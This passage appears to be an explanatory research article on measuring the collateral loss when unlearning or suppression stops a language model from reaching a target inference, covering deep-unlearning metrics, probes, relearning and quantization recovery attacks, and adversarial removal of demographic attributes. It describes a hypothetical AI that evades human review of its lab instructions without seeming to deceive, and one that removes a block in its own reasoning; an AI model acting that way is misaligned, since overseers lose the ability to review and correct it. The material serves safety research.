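# Measuring what an AI system loses when an unwanted inference is suppressed

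## What it means to suppress an inference, and how the cost is measured

An epistemic exclusion is a limit that keeps an AI system from modelling one chosen part of reality while it reasons as well as it can about everything else. The term is used in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend. Yudkowsky (2015) presented the idea as hypothetical in *Epistemic exclusion*, writing that nobody had investigated how to build such a limit so that the system would preserve it. Developers of language models have since faced smaller versions of the problem. They may want a model that does not infer a user's age, cannot provide dangerous biological knowledge, or does not recognise when a conversation is a test. The conclusion or body of knowledge that they want the model not to reach or use is the target inference. Blocking it may also reduce permitted abilities,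 and any such reduction is collateral loss.

Yudkowsky asked how to make an AI that predicts the rest of the world extremely well but neither knows nor wants to know what is inside your basement. Most facts are linked to many others. An electricity bill, a delivery of shelving and a plumber's invoice are all evidence about the basement, and a system that predicts them well already has much of what it needs to describe the room. Yudkowsky expected naive methods to produce an AI that builds something that plays the role of a model of the basement without technically being one, because its accuracy about everything else depends on it.

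He also imagined a very good mathematician who never learns whether 333 is a prime number. An old check called casting out nines says that a number is a multiple of nine if its digits add up to a multiple of nine. The digits of 333 add up to nine, so she would have to skip the check for that one number. She would also have trouble multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), because the answer is 333 and 3 is plainly a factor. The fact about 333 is worth very little by itself, but to avoid learning it she would lose the free use of general methods that happen to lead to it.

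A designer seems to face a choice between leaving the linked facts and methods in place, which lets the system still reach the conclusion, and removing them, which also harms other inferences that depend on them. Yudkowsky added a qualification that makes this choice much less stark. People want exclusions for practical reasons, such as stopping an AI from modelling its programmers closely enough to manipulate them, and some level of exclusion would be good enough. The AI need not predict everything else perfectly while knowing nothing about the excluded part. If so, the question is how much suppression developers can get, and for how much loss.

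A later forum essay, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, questions whether an exclusion would last. In its scenario, an advanced AI notices a strange block in its own thinking, cannot rule out that a hostile party put it there, and removes it. The essay relies on this one imagined case, as its author admits. It also concerns systems that redesign their own reasoning, so measurements on a model that does not modify itself cannot settle whether an exclusion would last in such systems.

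### Reaching the same conclusion by another route

A related worry from 2023 is called deep deceptiveness. Suppose developers have trained an AI to shut down any thought that resembles deceiving its operators. The AI designs experiments and sends instructions to a biology laboratory, where people read the long ones before acting on them and sometimes throw them away. The AI cannot ask how to avoid this review, because the question would trigger the block. It can still notice that long, unfamiliar instructions lead to long delays, because noticing delays is an ordinary part of planning. When its attempts to explain the delays keep stalling, it uses a method that has worked on other stalled problems and restates the situation as an abstract network of points and weighted connections, with a goal to reach. It searches the network and finds a plan to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen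 small requests before the large one. Translated back into ordinary terms, the plan is a way to evade human review, although no step in finding it looked like deception.

The story is deliberately fanciful, and the argument does not depend on its details. Whether deceiving the operators would help the AI achieve its immediate goals is a fact about the world, and skills that are good for discovering useful facts in general will tend to discover this one. Developers can train a model to avoid openly thinking about deception without making it much worse at its work, but training it never to restate a problem or combine familiar techniques in a new way would severely limit what it can do. According to the argument, developers have two other options. They could ensure that deception really would not help the AI, or they could understand its reasoning well enough to catch the dangerous combinations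 as they arise.

Most of this also applies to inferences that don't involve deception. A writer's age is the same whether or not the model is allowed to infer it, and the model can infer it in several ways through general reasoning.

One serious reply is that the block can be as general as the reasoning it restricts. Developers would give the AI a classifier that marks down both deceptive plans and plans of the form "search hard for something that works like deception without counting as it". An AI with this aversion would not look for workarounds and could only find one by accident. On this view, a cleverer system may still reframe problems in new ways that make the classifier fail, but a sufficiently robust classifier might prevent this by translating each plan back and examining it from several angles before letting it through. The two positions differ on whether such a classifier is practical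 to build. If it is, the AI should lose little beyond the computation needed to run the check. It would still have a good concept of deception, because it would need one to recognise the plans it rejects.

These positions imply different experimental results. If the argument from linked facts and recombined steps is right, suppression will hold against direct questions and fail against indirect ones, and where developers make it hold against both, the model will get worse at neighbouring subjects and at reasoning in general. If a good-enough exclusion is possible, some methods will suppress the target on every route the testers try, with a small loss limited to subjects close to the target. According to the deep-deceptiveness argument, training against a bad thought will look easy in weak systems and become hard as general skill grows, so success with little loss in a small model fits both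 views. The informative results are how the loss changes as models become more capable and as the target test covers more routes to the conclusion.

### Testing before and after

The basic experiment gives a model the same tests before and after the intervention. A target test checks whether the model still makes the target inference. A general benchmark checks for unintended damage across a broad range of abilities. This is usually MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. The experiment should also include a near-neighbour test, which covers permitted abilities close to the target, such as ordinary biology when the target is hazardous biology. Some researchers draw this test from MMLU itself. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), for example, splits MMLU into an adjacent part and a general part.

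Raw scores on multiple-choice tests mislead, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. A fair measure asks what share of the score above guessing has gone. Let T₀ and T₁ be the target scores before and after the intervention, G₀ and G₁ the general scores, and "chance" the score from guessing on the test in question. Then:

suppression = (T₀ − T₁) / (T₀ − chance)

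loss = (G₀ − G₁) / (G₀ − chance)

The near-neighbour test takes the same formula as the general one. All the scores in the following example are invented.

| Test (invented scores, in per cent) | Before | After | Chance | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 64 | 30 | 25 | 34/39 = 87% |
| Near-neighbour | 60 | 48 | 25 | 12/35 = 34% |
| General | 58 | 57 | 25 | 1/33 = 3% |

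Without the correction for guessing, the target score falls by about half (34 points out of 64), so the suppression looks half finished even though only five points above guessing remain. The middle row of the table matters because a report covering only the target and the general benchmark would describe this intervention as 87% suppression for a 3% loss, and would miss the one-third loss in the neighbouring subject.

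A suppression figure above 100% is suspect. It means that the model now scores below chance, and to choose the right answer less often than random guessing would, the model must still have some way of distinguishing it from the others.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also corrects for chance, which it sets at 0.25, but it divides by the distance from chance to a perfect score. On that scale, the invented general benchmark stands at 0.44 before suppression and 0.43 after. These scores describe how good the model is, whereas the formula above describes how much of its starting ability it has lost. The same paper multiplies its unlearning score by its utility score. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) instead calculates the fractional drop from the original model in both the targeted ability and the retained abilities, then subtracts the second from the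 first. Combining the two results into a single number makes methods easier to rank, but it hides the trade-off between suppression and lost ability, which matters here. Under subtraction, a method that achieves 90% suppression at a 30% loss ties with one that achieves 60% at no loss, though a developer worried about pathogens is unlikely to consider them equal.

A small drop in score may also be noise. A score of 58% on a 1,000-question benchmark has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than a one-point drop. Comparing the original and altered models question by question narrows the uncertainty. Even a real drop may have no connection with the target, since almost any change to a trained model does some damage. Experimenters can estimate this damage with a control intervention, which is a change of the same size and kind that is unrelated to the target. For example, they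 could apply the same method to the same number of texts about medieval pottery. If that also lowers the score by one point, the original one-point drop gives no information about how the target is linked to the rest of what the model knows.

The choice of the "before" model can also distort the result. Much of the evidence comes from unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen material. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out that two common unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, require researchers to first train the model further on both the material to be forgotten (the forget set) and the material to be kept (the retain set). This preparation alone substantially lowers the model's score on an instruction-following test. Comparing the unlearned model with the original would wrongly attribute that damage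 to unlearning. Comparing it with the prepared model avoids this mistake, but the prepared model has already lost some of its ability to follow instructions, so unlearning has less left to remove.

*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) uses a full version of this design. It sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 texts each, and measured the damage on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about different topics. In one configuration, it also used multiple-choice questions to test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, after gradient ascent, which adjusts the model so that the forget texts become less likely. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.1% on the forget set, from 57.9% to 54.3% on the same topic, and from 59.0% to 56.2% on distant topics. The collateral loss shrinks with distance, as the argument from linked facts would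 suggest, but it does not reach zero, and it is rather large relative to the nine-point fall on the forget set.

The size of the unintended damage depends on the measure. Su and colleagues mainly used perplexity, which rises as a model predicts a text less well. In the same configuration, it rose to 4.97 times its original value on the forget set, 3.49 times on the same topic and 2.31 times on distant topics. They compare such rises on a logarithmic scale. Calculated that way from these averages, the damage on distant topics is about half the intended damage. Measured by accuracy, it is less than a third. A model can evidently become much worse at predicting text on a subject before it starts getting the answers wrong.

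Gradient ascent is also a crude method that does nothing to protect the retain set. Part of the damage it does is excess loss, which comes from imprecision. The rest is necessary loss, which any successful suppression would cause. Separating the two requires comparing methods at equal suppression, which is hard, because a method that forgets little will usually do little damage. The two gentler methods that Su and colleagues tried did much less damage everywhere, but they also raised perplexity on the forget set by no more than 65%, whereas gradient ascent multiplied it almost thirteenfold on another model, Qwen2.5-7B.

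### Not knowing, not concluding and not saying

Suppose a model does no better than chance on a target test that involves estimating a letter writer's age. It may lack knowledge of how vocabulary and cultural references vary with age. It may have that knowledge but not use it when reading the letter. Or it may estimate the age while computing its reply but leave the estimate out of its answer. The target test gives the same score in all three cases.

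An inference about a user's age can be suppressed by removing the knowledge it depends on or by keeping the estimate out of the model's answers. A model without knowledge of how language varies with age will also be poor at dating a manuscript or writing dialogue for a grandmother. If the model still estimates the user's age but doesn't state it, it may lose no ability, but the estimate can still influence its advice.

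Researchers make a broader distinction between removal, which eliminates an ability from the model, and suppression, which leaves the ability in the model but keeps it from showing. The suppression formula measures only the model's observable behavior, so a score of 87% may describe either. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes suppression as the more practical aim because thorough removal may require changing all of a model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and may make the model less useful. Suppression can act on the input text, the model's internal state, or the scores the model uses to pick its next word.

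Removing data does not guarantee that a model will fail to reach the unwanted conclusion. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from the strictest kind of removal, which is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted data. Given a person's address and demographic details, that model may still infer the state of their health from what it has learned about similar people, much as it could work out a deleted family relation from the relations that remain. Developers can delete more, but it is hard to say where they should stop. Bogen and colleagues observe that, to keep an image model from ever drawing Spiderman, one could delete everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That would probably work, but the model would also lose that knowledge for every other use. An output filter avoids the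 deletion by checking what the model produces, but the filter has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains the knowledge.

A model's answers alone don't show whether an ability is gone or hidden. Researchers can check with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes an input) to test whether they carry some piece of information. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) applied probes to classification models that had supposedly unlearned one class. After one unlearning method, a probe still identified the forgotten class with 92.49% accuracy, against 92.65% for the retained classes. This is strong evidence that the information survived in a usable form, but weaker evidence that the unlearning failed, because the probe is itself trained and may be able to use general-purpose features to recognise a class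 that was never in the model's training data. Running the same probe test on a model that never learned the class would show how much of the 92% to discount.

Unlike a probe, steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations while it runs. Researchers can use it to suppress an inference or to test whether a suppressed one comes back. In a relearning attack, they briefly train the suppressed model on related material and check whether the target ability returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. A quick return suggests that the ability was hidden rather than removed, but *TRIAGE* reports a case in which the further training mostly repaired a model that unlearning had badly damaged, raising its general accuracy from 0.26, close to guessing, to 0.55. Relearning results therefore also need to be reported alongside a general benchmark.

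### Costs that look too high or too low

Knowledge that seems lost as a side effect may, like the suppressed inference itself, be hidden rather than gone. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then began teaching it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to around 10%. But even at the end of the new training, when they retrained the model for a single pass on half of the old questions, it answered about 96% of the other half correctly. It could not have learned those answers from the retraining, so almost all of the apparent loss was loss of access to knowledge the model still had.

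*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) has since described a mechanism for a similar collapse. Training on new facts shifts the internal representations of all the old facts in one common direction. This stops the part of the network that produces answers from reading them, but leaves their positions relative to one another mostly intact. Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in a small model, though individual facts were still being lost more slowly. Neither experiment involved unlearning, but unlearning is usually further training of the same general kind, so a sudden fall on a general benchmark may overstate what the model has permanently lost. The fall would still affect users until somebody repaired it, and it counts as excess loss because a better method could avoid it.

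The opposite error occurs when a benchmark does not cover what depends on the target. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, examined a model that other researchers had altered with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous biology and tries to preserve them elsewhere. The model's MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.4%, a loss of about 3% by the formula above. Ko and colleagues then wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set and removed any that the forget set itself could answer. A second language model graded answers to the remaining 105 questions from 1 to 10. The unlearned model received the lowest grade on 45.7% of them, typically for incomplete or unintelligible text, while the original model never received it. The unlearned model failed, for example, on a question about how virology relates to other sciences.

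Ko and colleagues also report a failure rate of 98.7% on questions further from biology. They built that set by training a question-writer to find prompts on which the unlearned model breaks down, so the figure shows that failures exist across a wide range of topics but does not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The 45.7% is a better guide to the losses missing from the 3% figure, because it comes from questions that were not chosen for being difficult for this model.

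## Making a model forget a family fact that other facts imply

Nobody can list all the ordinary biology that leads to a hazardous protocol, so we don't know how much a model must lose when the protocol is suppressed. Researchers can write out the full list for facts about a family. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model retains the facts about who Camila's husband is and that he is Wyatt's father, the forgotten fact follows in one step.

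In 2024, researchers used this example to introduce deep unlearning, a stricter standard for forgetting. The model must lose the target fact and enough of the surrounding facts that the target no longer follows from what remains. Because the researchers defined this standard in logical terms, they could calculate how much the model must forget for each target.

### Which facts have to go

Let K be the set of facts the model knows and R a set of inference rules. One rule is that if A's husband is B, and C's father is B, then A's child is C. (It would fail for a stepmother, but the definitions treat every rule as exact.) The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), contains every fact in K, every fact that the rules yield from those, every fact that they yield from the enlarged set, and so on until nothing new appears. Let U be the set of facts that the model no longer knows after unlearning.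 The method has deeply unlearned the target fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

In words, no chain of rules leads from the remaining facts back to k.

A method could meet this standard by making the model forget everything. The researchers therefore defined a minimal deep unlearning set, U*. Removing U* from K makes k impossible to deduce, and restoring any single member of U* makes k deducible again. A target fact often has several such sets, because removing either premise is enough to break a deduction that needs both.

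Two scores compare what the model forgot with these sets:

recall = the largest value of |U ∩ U*| / |U*| over all minimal sets U*

accuracy = |K \ (U ∪ U*)| / |K \ U*|

Recall is the share of the best-fitting minimal set that the model has forgotten. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows.

A family of three is small enough to score by hand. In this example, the model knows ten facts about Camila, her husband Xavier, and their child Wyatt. Four are about family: Camila's child is Wyatt, Wyatt's mother is Camila, Camila's husband is Xavier, and Wyatt's father is Xavier. The other six are each person's birth year and job. The example uses the rule above and one more: if C's mother is A, then A's child is C. To be unable to deduce the target, the model must forget the child fact itself, the mother fact, and either the husband fact or the father fact. This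 gives two minimal sets of three facts each, and each set leaves seven facts outside it.

| Facts the model forgets (invented example) | Does the target still follow? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| child | yes | 1/3 = 0.33 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| child, mother | yes, from husband and father | 2/3 = 0.67 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| child, mother, father | no | 3/3 = 1.00 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| child, mother, father, husband | no | 3/3 = 1.00 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
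| child, mother, father, two jobs | no | 3/3 = 1.00 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

In the third row, the model has lost two of the nine permitted facts, but its accuracy is still perfect. These two facts are the necessary loss. Accuracy excludes the whole minimal set, because counting them as errors would penalise a method for doing what the standard requires. Accuracy falls when the model also forgets the husband fact, because forgetting one premise was enough. In the last row, the model has lost four permitted facts, two as necessary loss and two as excess. The accuracy score reflects only the excess, while the necessary loss can be found from the size of the minimal set.

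If recall is below 1, the target can still be deduced from the facts the model retains. If it couldn't be, we could restore the forgotten facts one at a time, skipping any that would make the target deducible again. The facts still missing at the end would form a minimal set, and since the model had forgotten all of them, recall would have been 1. Even a recall of 0.9 therefore leaves at least one complete way to deduce the target.

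### Keeping the premises and blocking the rule

This calculation assumes that only facts can be removed, not rules. A developer could instead leave the model all nine permitted facts and stop it from using them to infer who Camila's child is. Blocking the rules for everyone would leave the model unable to infer any child from a marriage, which is a loss of reasoning rather than knowledge. Blocking them only for Camila, much as Yudkowsky's mathematician skips one check for one number, might do little damage. The researchers tested neither version.

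Whether this alternative is enough depends on whom the developer wants to stop. Someone trying to learn about Camila's family can ask the model who her husband is and who Wyatt's father is, then draw the conclusion without help. The developer can stop that person only by making the model forget one of those facts. If the developer only wants to keep the model itself from reaching the conclusion, as with a model that should not guess its user's age, blocking the inference step would be enough.

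The deep-unlearning scores cannot detect that second kind of success, in which the model keeps both premises but never combines them. The researchers check which facts the model still gives when asked and then compute the closure of those facts separately, so the model never has to make the deduction. A model that doesn't combine the premises therefore gets the same recall as one that does.

### Seven hundred invented facts

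The dataset, now called Eval-DU, describes 100 fictitious people. It has 400 facts about family relationships, 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules for deducing family relationships from one another. The researchers trained four models on these facts until the models had memorised them: GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion), Llama2-7b (7 billion) and Llama3-8b (8 billion). They then made the models forget 55 family facts, five from each of 11 types of relationship, one at a time.

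Finding every minimal set is too slow in a network of this size, so the researchers used an approximate search. It starts by marking the target for removal. For each way a rule could restore a marked fact, it marks at least one premise, continuing until no rule can restore any marked fact. It then unmarks any fact that need not be removed. Different choices along the way lead to different minimal sets, and for more than half of the targets the search produced between 6 and 17 of them. If the search missed the set that best fits what a model forgot, the reported recall is too low.

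The researchers tried gradient ascent and three other methods:

- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes down the target answer, as gradient ascent does, while limiting how far the model drifts from its original state.
- The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the target fact, then subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original.
- "Who's Harry Potter" uses the same kind of overfitted copy but makes its correction to the output probabilities, lowering those of words that the copy favours more than the original does.

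Each method has a strength setting. Raising it makes the model forget more of the minimal set, but also more of everything else. The researchers varied this setting and recorded the accuracy that remained once recall had reached at least 0.8. The table gives the averages over the 55 targets.

| Accuracy at recall of at least 0.8 | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
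| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any model. The figures for "Who's Harry Potter" are very low because the method lowers the probability of only those words that the overfitted copy prefers. Increasing its strength beyond a certain point therefore doesn't make the model forget any more.

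By contrast, gradient ascent made the models forget the target fact alone without a significant loss of accuracy. A developer who tested only the direct question would conclude that the method works and loses almost nothing else. But the remaining facts would still imply the target, as in the first row of the hand-scored example.

The excess loss is large compared with the necessary loss. Gradient ascent left Llama2-7b with an accuracy of 0.77, which means it lost about 160 of some 700 facts. The researchers say that deeply unlearning one fact can require removing more than ten, but even a minimal set of 15 would be only about 2% of the dataset. The 0.8 threshold is also lenient, since the target remains deducible at any recall below 1, so complete success may well cause a greater loss than the table shows.

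The losses were concentrated in family facts. At a recall of at least 0.8, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts on the two Llama models, but only about 60% of the family facts. The models therefore forgot roughly 40% of the family facts outside the minimal set and at least 80% of the facts inside it. Some of the forgetting seems to follow the links between facts, but the difference between these two percentages exaggerates the effect, because every minimal set includes the target itself and recall uses the best fit among many sets.

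All four methods received only the target fact, without the premises that also had to be removed. They could therefore reach a high recall only if the damage from unlearning the target spread to the right related facts. This fairly tests what happens when a developer submits a single deletion request, but it gives little idea of what a method could achieve with the minimal set as its forget set. The experiment also lacks a control intervention, such as applying gradient ascent equally strongly to a fact that no rule can restore, like a person's job.

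Gradient ascent, NPO and the task-vector method did better on the larger models, typically by around 0.1 in accuracy or more. The researchers suggest that larger models may better capture how facts are related, which would help these methods remove the right ones. The deep-deceptiveness argument predicts the opposite trend, but this result does not count against it, because the argument concerns the model's own reasoning and the researchers computed the deductions outside the model. The models also differ in ways other than size.

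The rules leave out some clues in the dataset. Children take their father's surname, so the name "Wyatt Ross" suggests that his father is a Ross. They are also usually born in the same state as a parent. These clues would help someone guess a family fact, though they don't prove it. A model can pass the deep-unlearning test with all of them intact.

### Real facts that only make the target likely

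In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) extended the test to inferences of this weaker kind, using real facts from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each of two models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they chose 200 target facts that the model already affirmed with confidence. They asked the model about possible connections between the people, places and organisations around each target, allowing the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They kept the connections that the model affirmed with enough confidence, in chains of up to three steps, as the target's supporting facts.

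The judge, a stronger model (OpenAI's o4-mini), was told to rate from 0 to 5 how confidently one could infer the target using only these supporting facts. The main score is the average relative fall in this rating after unlearning, where 1 means that the judge can no longer infer any of the targets. Wei and colleagues also calculated a version in which the judge saw only the model's answer about the target itself. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 targets. Where they disagreed, the students had often missed a route through 50 to 100 supporting facts, or the judge had overlooked a step in a longer chain.

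One target was the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer had high confidence in this fact, but it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. These two facts don't strictly imply the target, since a company can own buildings by many architects, but the judge could still infer it from them. Across most combinations of model, method and training format, unlearning looked at least 20% less effective when the judge had the supporting facts, and in more than half it looked over 30% less effective.

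Wei and colleagues measured collateral loss with a near-neighbour test and a general benchmark, MMLU. For the near-neighbour test, they took 2,000 facts close to the targets but outside the supporting sets and counted how many of the model's answers stayed the same. The results below come from runs that presented the targets as questions with the same three answer options. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the targets with ordinary training on other facts. LoRA changes a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

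| Method and model | Fall in rating, target answer only | Fall in rating, with supporting facts | Supporting facts kept | Neighbouring answers unchanged | MMLU (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+, whole model, Llama | 0.956 | 0.904 | 0.9% | 17.5% | 63.3% → 62.7% |
| Gradient ascent, whole model, Llama | 0.796 | 0.622 | 27.0% | 26.2% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| NPO, LoRA, Llama | 0.690 | 0.585 | 6.3% | 93.6% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
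| NPO, LoRA, Qwen | 0.055 | 0.004 | 96.5% | 92.9% | 63.7% → 64.1% |

NegGrad+ has the best unlearning score in the table, but it also changed more than four-fifths of the neighbouring answers. The judge can no longer infer the targets because almost none of the supporting facts are left, so a damaged model scores better on this measure than an intact one. The damage barely shows on MMLU, the general benchmark, where the model lost less than 2% of its score above guessing.

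The model may still know the facts it seems to have lost. The method trained it away from answering "Yes" to one kind of question, and the tests of supporting and neighbouring facts use the same kind. It kept only 17.5% of its answers, less than the one-third expected from picking among three options at random, which suggests that it has changed how it answers these questions in general, perhaps by no longer saying "Yes". MMLU would not detect such a change because Wei and colleagues scored it by comparing the probabilities the model gave each option. They suggest that training on questions may harm the model's ability to follow instructions. Training on plain sentences did less harm to the neighbours, but on Llama none of the ten sentence-trained versions lowered the judge's rating by more than 8% when the judge had the supporting facts.

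NPO with LoRA on Llama comes closest to selective forgetting. It lowered the judge's rating by more than half and removed most of the supporting facts, while 93.6% of the neighbouring answers stayed the same. If this result is sound, it is evidence that a target can be made hard to infer without ruining the knowledge around it. But the two kinds of fact are scored differently. A supporting fact counts as lost when the model's confidence falls below the threshold, even if the model still answers "Yes". Neighbouring facts are scored only on whether the answer stays the same, however far confidence falls. A general drop in confidence would therefore look like selective forgetting. Applying the confidence rule to the neighbouring facts too would show whether that happened. The same method achieved nothing on Qwen.

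### Questions that need the forgotten fact

A judge that collects supporting facts can infer a fact that the unlearned model may never infer itself. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead ask the model questions that it can answer only by reasoning. For example, after a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they ask it on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. A correct answer suggests that the model still used the fact it was supposed to have forgotten.

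Here the model must infer another fact from the target, whereas in the Camila example it infers the target from other facts. The test is also less conclusive, because the model may know or guess without the target that a man called Louis Joseph was European. A model that had never learned the target would show how many of these questions can be answered without it, but Qian and colleagues did not include one.

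They wrote questions with six logical structures. The continent question joins two facts in a chain. The others require the model to apply a general rule to a case, replace a name with an alias, find what two things have in common, rule out alternatives, or reason backwards from a denied consequence. They tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The tests used 500 questions per structure from MQuAKE, a set of real-world facts, and a smaller set about the Harry Potter books. They measured forget quality as the share of a model's original accuracy that unlearning removed.

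The scores varied widely with the form of the question. On Llama, the task-vector method removed 63.5% of the accuracy on chained questions but only 27.6% on questions that require backward reasoning. Gradient ascent removed 72.0% on direct questions and 33.3% on those answered by elimination. Attention shifting, which reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget set, produced a forget quality of −54.8% on questions about applying a rule, meaning the model answered far more of them correctly after unlearning than before. Most earlier tests with multi-step questions used only chains, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed these differences.

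A low score on these questions can also mean that the model has stopped reasoning well. PALU, a method that evens out the probabilities of the model's leading candidate words near the start of a sensitive answer, cut Llama's accuracy by only 21.0% on direct questions, but by between 76% and 81% on questions about aliases, common features and elimination. It also roughly halved the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a general reasoning benchmark. A model that reasons badly will fail multi-step questions whether or not it still knows the facts. Similarly, Wei and colleagues' damaged model scored well because it affirmed almost nothing.

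Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the missing answers by sampling five answers instead of taking the most likely one, by repeating the key words of the question, or by rounding the model's parameters to four bits each. None of these attacks retrains the model, and retraining would be a more demanding test. Rounding alone brought back 85.7% of the direct answers that gradient ascent had removed from Llama and 88.5% of the multi-step ones. Sampling often recovered more multi-step answers than direct ones, but one correct answer among the five counted as a recovery, and five guesses at a continent, for example, have a fair chance of including the right one.

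The tests show a three-way trade-off between forgetting, resistance to recovery, and reasoning ability, and no method did well on all three with any of the models. On Llama, the activation-scrambling method RMU kept 99.2% of the reasoning score but removed only 22.0% of the accuracy on direct questions, and the strongest attack recovered 76.3% of the multi-step answers it had suppressed. With PALU, no attack recovered more than 12.9%, but the reasoning score fell by half. The paper's text gives PALU a forget quality of 93.0% on this model, which does not match the paper's own results by question type, which range from −26.0% to 80.6%.

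Qian and colleagues call this both an "impossible triangle" and an empirical trade-off, and "trade-off" fits their evidence better. They chose one configuration for each method and model, aiming for meaningful forgetting without a collapse in ability, so the comparison doesn't show the best that each method could achieve. A method other than the six they compared might also do better on all three measures.

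### How much of the loss is necessary

Only the experiment on invented families quantifies the necessary loss, which is small. The researchers calculated it from the rules rather than inferring it from the best result any method achieved. Because all the facts are invented, experimenters could test whether a model can reach that level by training a fresh copy of each model on the 700 facts minus one minimal set. The fresh copy should score close to 1 on both recall and accuracy. If it did, the whole gap between gradient ascent's 0.77 and the fresh copy's score would be excess loss. If it scored much lower, something other than the unlearning method would be causing part of the damage.

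The number of facts a developer must remove is small under 48 strict rules about families, but real knowledge has many more connections. Adding a rule can never reduce that number, because any removal that blocks the target under the longer list of rules also blocks it under the shorter one. Likely inferences work like additional rules. If surnames and birthplaces count as evidence about Camila's family, a developer has to remove some of those too, which also removes some of what the model knows about people who have nothing to do with the target. Developers who filter training data face the same difficulty, since a model can infer a censored fact from hints scattered across many documents.

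A developer can limit this growth by accepting some remaining risk. Wei and colleagues allow for this by defining a target as unlearned once the judge's rating falls to a chosen level or below. Their definition makes precise Yudkowsky's remark that some level of exclusion would be good enough. The necessary loss then depends on the chosen level and on how good the judge is at inference. A better judge can infer the target from fewer clues, so a removal that is sufficient when o4-mini is the judge may not be sufficient with its successors. Measuring the effect of the judge's ability would require finding minimal sets for several judges of increasing ability, with the same targets and the same acceptable rating.

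## Hiding a writer's age, sex or location from a model

The identity of Camila's child follows from a short list of facts that developers could remove, but the clues to a writer's age lie in the text's wording, which a model needs in order to understand it. One approach is to leave the text unchanged and alter the model's representation of it, meaning the activations that the model's later steps use.

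### Training against an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried to hide a writer's race, gender and age group (18 to 34, or 35 and over) from models that classified tweets. The researchers deleted the emojis or mentions of other users from the tweets, then had each model predict either whether the emojis had been positive or negative, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The race labels came from a collection of tweets sorted by the writers' locations and words, so they really distinguish African-American English from Standard American English. The researchers balanced the data so that random guessing would score about 50% on every task and attribute.

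Models pick up such attributes without being trained to. Elazar and Goldberg could recover race from the representations of an existing emoji-prediction model with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for a model they trained specifically to predict race.

Their own models had an encoder, which turns a tweet into a representation, and a classifier, which uses the representation to predict (for example) sentiment. To hide race, they added an adversary, a second classifier that tries to predict race from the same representation. Each training step then works as follows:

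1. The encoder turns a tweet into a representation.
2. The classifier predicts the sentiment, and the adversary predicts the race.
3. Training adjusts both of them to make fewer mistakes.
4. Training adjusts the encoder so that the classifier makes fewer mistakes and the adversary makes more.

The encoder therefore minimises (sentiment error) − λ × (race error), where λ sets how much weight hiding race receives.

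The adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there, which suggested that the encoder no longer represented race. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its representations. After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary scored 49.0% on race and the attacker scored 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker scored 59.7%. The two classifiers had the same design, so the attacker's higher accuracy was not due to a more powerful model. The attacker probably did better because it learned from a fixed encoder, while the adversary learned from one that changed at every step.

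The table compares models trained with and without an adversary. The last two columns show suppression and loss, calculated with the formulas from the first section, using 50% as chance and the attacker's accuracy as the target test.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy | Main-task accuracy | Suppression | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% → 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% | 59% | 16% |
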